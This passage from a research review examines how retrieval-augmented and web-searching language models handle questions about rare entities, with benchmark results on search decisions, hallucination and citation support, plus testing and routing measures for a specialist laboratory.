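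On PopQA, the best system with a threshold reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any system without one. It combined Contriever with a method in which the model first writes its own background passage. With BM25, GPT-3 searched for only 40% of the questions, and the threshold cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. On EntityQuestions, which mostly covers obscure subjects, the threshold saved 15% at the same accuracy. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little from the threshold because they did better with search on almost every question.

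Page views suit this purpose because the system only has to separate famous subjects from obscure ones. The method requires a set of answered questions for each type of question, and the cutoff changes with the model. A subject's popularity is also a rough guide. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found that models can remember commonly discussed kinds of fact even about less common entities, and it used the frequency of both the entity and the kind of fact to decide when to search.

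### Why search engines miss rare names

Keyword search needs matching words, so it can miss a passage that uses a synonym. Learned search engines, also called dense retrievers, avoid this by turning the question and every passage into long lists of numbers. They return the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Training adjusts the numbers so that questions are close to passages that answer them.

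Learned search engines work less well for names that training seldom covered. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from simple facts in Wikidata, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The learned engines did far worse on them than keyword search. They handled common entities, but handled uncommon ones only if they had been trained on the same form of question. When an engine has learned little about a name, it relies on the parts it recognises. Asked where John XIX, a medieval pope, was born, Contriever returned a page about John X, the present patriarch of Antioch. It matched the common word "John" but had learned too little about the numerals to tell the two names apart.

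Zhang and colleagues compared several newer engines in *RPDR* and found the same problem. The table gives the share of PopQA questions whose answer appeared in the first ten passages. The questions are grouped by whether their subject has a frequency count of 10 to 100, 100 to 10,000, or over 10,000.

| Search method | Rare subjects | Middle group | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
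| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed, a larger learned engine | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| RPDR or BM25, chosen for each question | 79.1% | 78.7% | 81.3% |

RPDR is Contriever with extra training on questions about obscure subjects. Zhang and colleagues generated these questions from Wikidata and kept only those that a second model could reconstruct from the engine's numerical encoding, because they expected such questions to be easier to learn. Training on a random selection of the generated questions helped less (66.8% on rare subjects). The last row adds a small classifier trained on 10,000 examples to recognize when keyword search does better.

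Better search produced better answers. GPT-3.5 alone correctly answered 22.7% of the questions about rare subjects and 50.3% of those about popular ones. With the search method RPDR, it answered 41.4% and 52.1% correctly, so the gap shrank from 28 percentage points to 11.

Even with retrieved passages, GPT-3.5 answered only 41.4% of questions on rare subjects correctly, although the answer was in the first ten passages for 74.5% of them. Part of the gap comes from misreading and part from the marking, which required the exact wording of the expected answer. A passage can also contain the right words without stating the fact. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 failed searches by hand and traced 72% to names with unusual spellings or characters, such as the footballer Ernő Noskó's. Their extra training questions also resembled PopQA's, since both came from templates filled with Wikidata facts.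 On EntityQuestions, RPDR's lead over BM25 for rare subjects was only 6 points.

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which subjects a search engine will miss. They used a related subject as the query, such as Romanesque architecture when the target was a particular St Martin's Church, and hid the target among 799 candidates unrelated to the query. Contriever placed the target in its top 50 about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The test is harsh because a related subject is a much vaguer query than a question. Still, the misses were systematic enough that a simple model could predict them from the numbers that represent a subject, before anyone ran a search.

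Taghavi and colleagues took documents that mention a subject at risk and added a copy of each to the index, expanded with background text from Wikipedia. This raised the average score of eight learned engines on three search tests by 3.4 to 4.5 points out of 100. They didn't sort subjects by rarity. The method also needs an encyclopedia entry, which the most obscure subjects don't have.

### Current models with web search

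Commercial assistants search the open web instead of a single copy of Wikipedia, and they can try several queries. This is often enough for short questions whose answer is on a public page. *SimpleQA Verified* reports nearly perfect scores when models can use tools, on questions that the same models often get wrong from memory.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* contains a harder test of 1,884 questions that require search. Half are built from facts about obscure Wikipedia subjects, which the questions describe indirectly. For one question, a model must find the month of 2017 in which the European Medicines Agency gave a drug, identified by its database number, a special designation for rare-disease treatments. Every model used the same search engine.

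| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |

These models date from 2025, and later ones probably do better. Rarity can't explain all the errors, because most questions require the model to combine several facts. Claude Opus 4.5 got the fewest right of the three and also the fewest wrong, so the best choice of model depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

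Longer answers on specialist subjects fare worse. *HalluHard* (2026) contains 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, chosen because they require information that is rare in training data. An automated judge follows each reference in an answer and reads the source in full. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference fails or the source doesn't support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. In many of the remaining cases, the source didn't match the claim attached to it. Errors in early replies also carried over into later ones.

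Models score nearly perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* but have a 30% error rate on *HalluHard*, largely because the tasks differ. *SimpleQA Verified* requires the model to find one date or name, while *HalluHard* requires it to write many claims, each with a source that supports it. Specialists more often need long, sourced answers of this kind.

### Whether models search when they should

A search tool doesn't help if the model answers from memory. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training had ended, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 1% of the questions about widely known facts. Mistral Small used search on 39 of its 191 news questions and got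 38 of those right. It didn't search on the other 152, and on 90 of those it replied that it lacked the information, although it had a search tool.

The good results depended partly on wording. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan score each model from −1 to 1, adding points when it searches and answers correctly and subtracting points when it doesn't search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with such a clue and about 0.57 on those without. The test covers recent events, not obscure ones, and each model answered each question only once. But a question about a minor painter's birthplace contains no word like "recent", so models may well search less reliably for rare facts than for new ones.

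Models also differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to four models. Another model scored the factual accuracy of the replies on a scale up to 5. When a prompt led a model to search, the team also collected that model's reply with search turned off.

| Model | Prompts it searched for | Accuracy with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it did not search for |
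|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Search improved accuracy for three of the four models. None did as well on prompts it searched for as on prompts it answered from memory, which suggests that search only partly makes up for missing knowledge. The scores are rough, though, because human markers came within a point of the judge only 67 to 77% of the time, and a judge without knowledge of an obscure fact may mark a correct reply as wrong.

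A model's instructions also affect how often it searches. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it ran searches on 478 prompts instead of 634. Two products built on the same model may therefore treat the same rare question differently.

### When there is no document to find

Most of the question sets in these experiments came from Wikipedia, Wikidata or facts that checkers could confirm online, so the tests provide little evidence about facts that no open page states. Searching for such facts can make models less reliable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on questions with an answer but made models worse at declining questions without one. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, with poor search results, and in long conversations. Models declined more often when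 the results included evidence that the question had no answer.

Specialists often ask questions that no source answers. A search for the function of a gene that nobody has studied will still return pages about similar genes, but few will mention that this gene is unstudied. The model then has enough material to write a plausible answer and little sign that the real answer is unknown.

Paywalls have a similar effect. If a search engine can read only a paper's abstract, the model may guess a measurement that appears in the full text. Abstracts alone may not help much, since supplying them did not consistently improve answers to questions about genes.

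### Measures for a specialist laboratory

A laboratory that wants to rely on a model for obscure entities should first test the model on its own. It can draw questions with confirmed answers from its records and sort them into bands by a count its field keeps, such as the number of papers about a gene or the number of times curators have annotated a term. A count of zero should have its own band, because ontology terms that curators had never used almost never got the right code. The test should also include questions with no known answer, to check whether the model declines when it should.

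The test should use the same product, settings and instructions as the daily work. The laboratory should check the logs to see when the model searched, and repeat the test after each version change. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 11 points either way with 50 questions in a band, and about 6 with 200.

For each band, the laboratory should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

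| Papers about the gene | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 92% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 to 999 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| Fewer than 10 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 33% |

The last column matters most to someone who already has an answer from a model. The evidence for this measure is strong, because accuracy was lower on rarer facts in nearly every study that sorted questions by rarity, and models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often they declined to answer.

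Each claim about a rare entity should come with a source the user can open and the sentence that supports it. In the replies that Amani and colleagues analysed, at least 15% of claims had no support in any page the model had retrieved, and these were the least accurate. ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation next to them. Only 1 to 2% of citations were invented links.

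A working link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim, so the reader still has to open the source. Another 14 to 53% of claims, depending on the platform, matched a page that the model had retrieved but not cited, and *HalluHard* found many claims that their sources didn't support. These studies show that claims without support are less reliable, but they did not test whether requiring a source makes a model more accurate. A model required to give a source might simply attach a loosely related page.

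Questions about codes, dates and measurements of rare entities are better sent to a curated database. The code for an obscure ontology term may appear in a single paper or none, while the ontology lists every code. A simple rule can cover many of these cases, such as looking up any gene that has only a provisional symbol. For other questions, the laboratory can set a cutoff as Mallen and colleagues did, using its own test results with and without search.

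The evidence for routing is indirect. Mallen and colleagues routed questions between a model's memory and Wikipedia, and Zhang and colleagues routed them between two ways of searching Wikipedia. Both methods gained about 5 points, but neither used a scientific database. Databases can also contain errors, such as the OpenAlex records that credited researchers with a namesake's papers. An empty field may mean that the information is unknown or that nobody has entered it yet.

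Finally, experts should check a larger share of the answers about rare entities. Suppose a project produces 1,000 answers, of which 800 concern well-studied genes, 150 concern genes in the middle band and 50 concern the rarest genes. At the error rates in the table above, about 72 are wrong. If experts have time to check 100 answers and pick them at random, they will find about seven errors. If they check all 50 answers about the rarest genes and 50 from the middle band, they will find about 24.

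About 33 of the 72 errors would be among the well-studied genes, because so many of the answers are about them, so some checks should go there too. This case for sampling is based on arithmetic and the laboratory's own error rates, not on a trial of the procedure. It also assumes that experts can recognise an error, but even an expert has to find the source to check a fact that appears in one paper from the 1930s.
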